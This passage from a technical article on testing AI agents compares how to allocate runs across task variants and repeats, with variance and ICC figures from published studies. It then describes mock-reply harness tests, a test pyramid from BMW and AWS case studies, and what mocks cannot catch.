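where σ_b² is the variance between variants (some are harder than others) and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same variant. Both plans have *nT* = 60, so the second term is the same, and only the number of variants makes a difference. With Miller's values of 1/12 and 1/6, the result is:

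- 60 × 1: (1/12)/60 + (1/6)/60 = 0.0042, a standard error of 6.5 percentage points
- 12 × 5: (1/12)/12 + (1/6)/60 = 0.0097, a standard error of 9.9 points

How much 60 × 1 helps depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance that comes from differences between variants:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The variance of the 12 × 5 plan is 1 + 4 × ICC times that of the 60 × 1 plan. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GAIA questions 64 times each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both old models by late 2026, and measured ICCs from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the model and difficulty level. At those values, the 12 × 5 plan would have a standard error about 1.5 to 2 times that of the 60 × 1 plan. Variants of a single task probably differ less than separate GAIA questions do, so the advantage of 60 × 1 may be smaller.

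They also give a simpler formula that treats all 60 runs as independent, which would produce 6.5 points for both plans in this example. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers this way because runs of the same question are related.

Results from a real benchmark also favour spreading runs across questions and prompt wordings over repeating the same ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that added new questions first, then new prompt wordings once the questions ran out. Repeating runs is probably more informative for agents, which take many more steps than answering a multiple-choice question requires.

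All these results concern the average, but a tester looking for bugs needs to know which variant breaks the agent. One run per variant can't show whether a failure came from the variant or from chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor."

Suppose one of the 60 variants always makes the agent fail, and the agent fails 20% of the time on each of the others. The table compares the two plans with a mixed one:

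| Plan | Chance of trying the broken variant | What the tester sees if she tries it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 variants × 1 run | 100% | About 13 failures, one of which is the real problem |
| 12 variants × 5 runs | 20% | One variant that fails all five runs, with a 0.4% chance that another does so by luck |
| 40 variants once, 8 planned repeats, 12 runs for rechecking failures | 67% | Usually one or two variants that fail three times in a row |

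In the mixed plan, the tester reruns only the variants that fail, up to twice each, which takes about 11 runs on average. She can then continue from snapshots of the variants that remain suspect or read their transcripts.

The tester chooses the eight planned repeats at random before seeing any results, so they show how often two runs of the same variant disagree.

In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) used random repeats in this way on a coding benchmark. They had five recorded runs for each of 880 tasks and wanted to estimate the average over all 4,400 runs from 1,100 of them. They drew one run of every task and a second run of 220 randomly chosen tasks. If two runs of the same task rarely disagree, the unseen runs probably agree as well, and the confidence interval can be narrower. In 15 of 16 model configurations, their intervals were narrower on average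 than those from 1,100 runs drawn at random, with a median reduction of 31%.

Eight repeats are far fewer than 220. Even if all eight pairs agreed, two runs of the same variant could disagree up to 31% of the time, at 95% confidence. A tester who mainly wants to find bugs might reasonably use those runs to test eight more variants.

### Fixed replies for every code change

Live runs are a poor way to check every small change to the harness. Suppose a suite has 100 live tests and each passes 99% of the time. All 100 will pass in only 37% of attempts, so a rule that blocks a change after any failure would block most harmless changes. Developers could repeat each test, using a stopping rule like the one in AgentAssay, but that takes time and money.

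They can instead replace the model with a mock, which accepts the same requests but returns replies written in advance. For example, the mock's reply could call the flight-change tool without a date, and the test would check that the harness rejects the call. The reply is the same every time, so one run is normally enough to test how the harness handles it.

Kohl and colleagues, from BMW and Amazon Web Services, arrange such tests in a pyramid. Many quick tests of single components form the base, tests of how the components work together come next, and a few tests of the whole agent sit at the top. An automated pipeline runs the levels in order and stops at the first level that fails, which avoids expensive live runs when a tool is broken.

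Their first case study is a prototype assistant for drivers. One test uses fixed replies for the greeting and vehicle check, then switches to the live model when the driver asks for winter tyres and suggests Monday. The test checks that the agent looks up free appointments and books one for fitting winter tyres, but doesn't check the wording of its reply. Like a snapshot, the fixed opening brings the agent to the point the developer wants to test, and the rest of the conversation can vary.

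In another test, a driver gives a new phone number, and a check of the log must confirm that the agent saved it. The developers can translate the driver's message into another language without changing the check.

Some tests of the cloud-failure agent do the reverse and give a live model fake tool results. For example, the tools might report a missing network rule, and the test checks whether the agent identifies it as the cause. This way, the developers don't have to break a real cloud account for each test.

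The two case studies show that such tests are practical, but they don't measure how many bugs the tests catch. Kohl and colleagues report that tests became faster and failures easier to trace, but they did not quantitatively compare testing with and without the method. A coverage report for the driver assistant shows that the tests exercised 96% of the measured code, which was only 136 statements.

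### What fixed replies cannot catch

A mock returns the same reply whatever the harness sends it. Suppose a developer shortens the airline agent's instructions and accidentally deletes the line about fares. The mock still returns a call to the fare lookup, so the test passes, while the live agent may start changing flights for free. Changes to the prompt or model and new error messages therefore need live runs, because a mock can't show how the model will respond.

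Fixed replies also cover only the cases that someone has thought of or recorded. A new model may format its tool calls in a way the harness can't read, and tests that replay old recordings won't catch this. If the tools are mocked too, the test may show little more than that the developer's mocks work with each other. Kohl and colleagues make the same point about replacing every component.

Live, varied runs are better for finding new failures. If the harness mishandled a reply, the developer can save that reply and test the harness against it on every code change. If the model made a bad decision, she can save the snapshot and run it several times whenever the prompt or model changes. Anthropic suggests keeping tasks the agent already handles in a separate regression suite with a pass rate near 100%, so that a drop points to something newly broken. The snapshot can join that suite once the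 agent passes it reliably.
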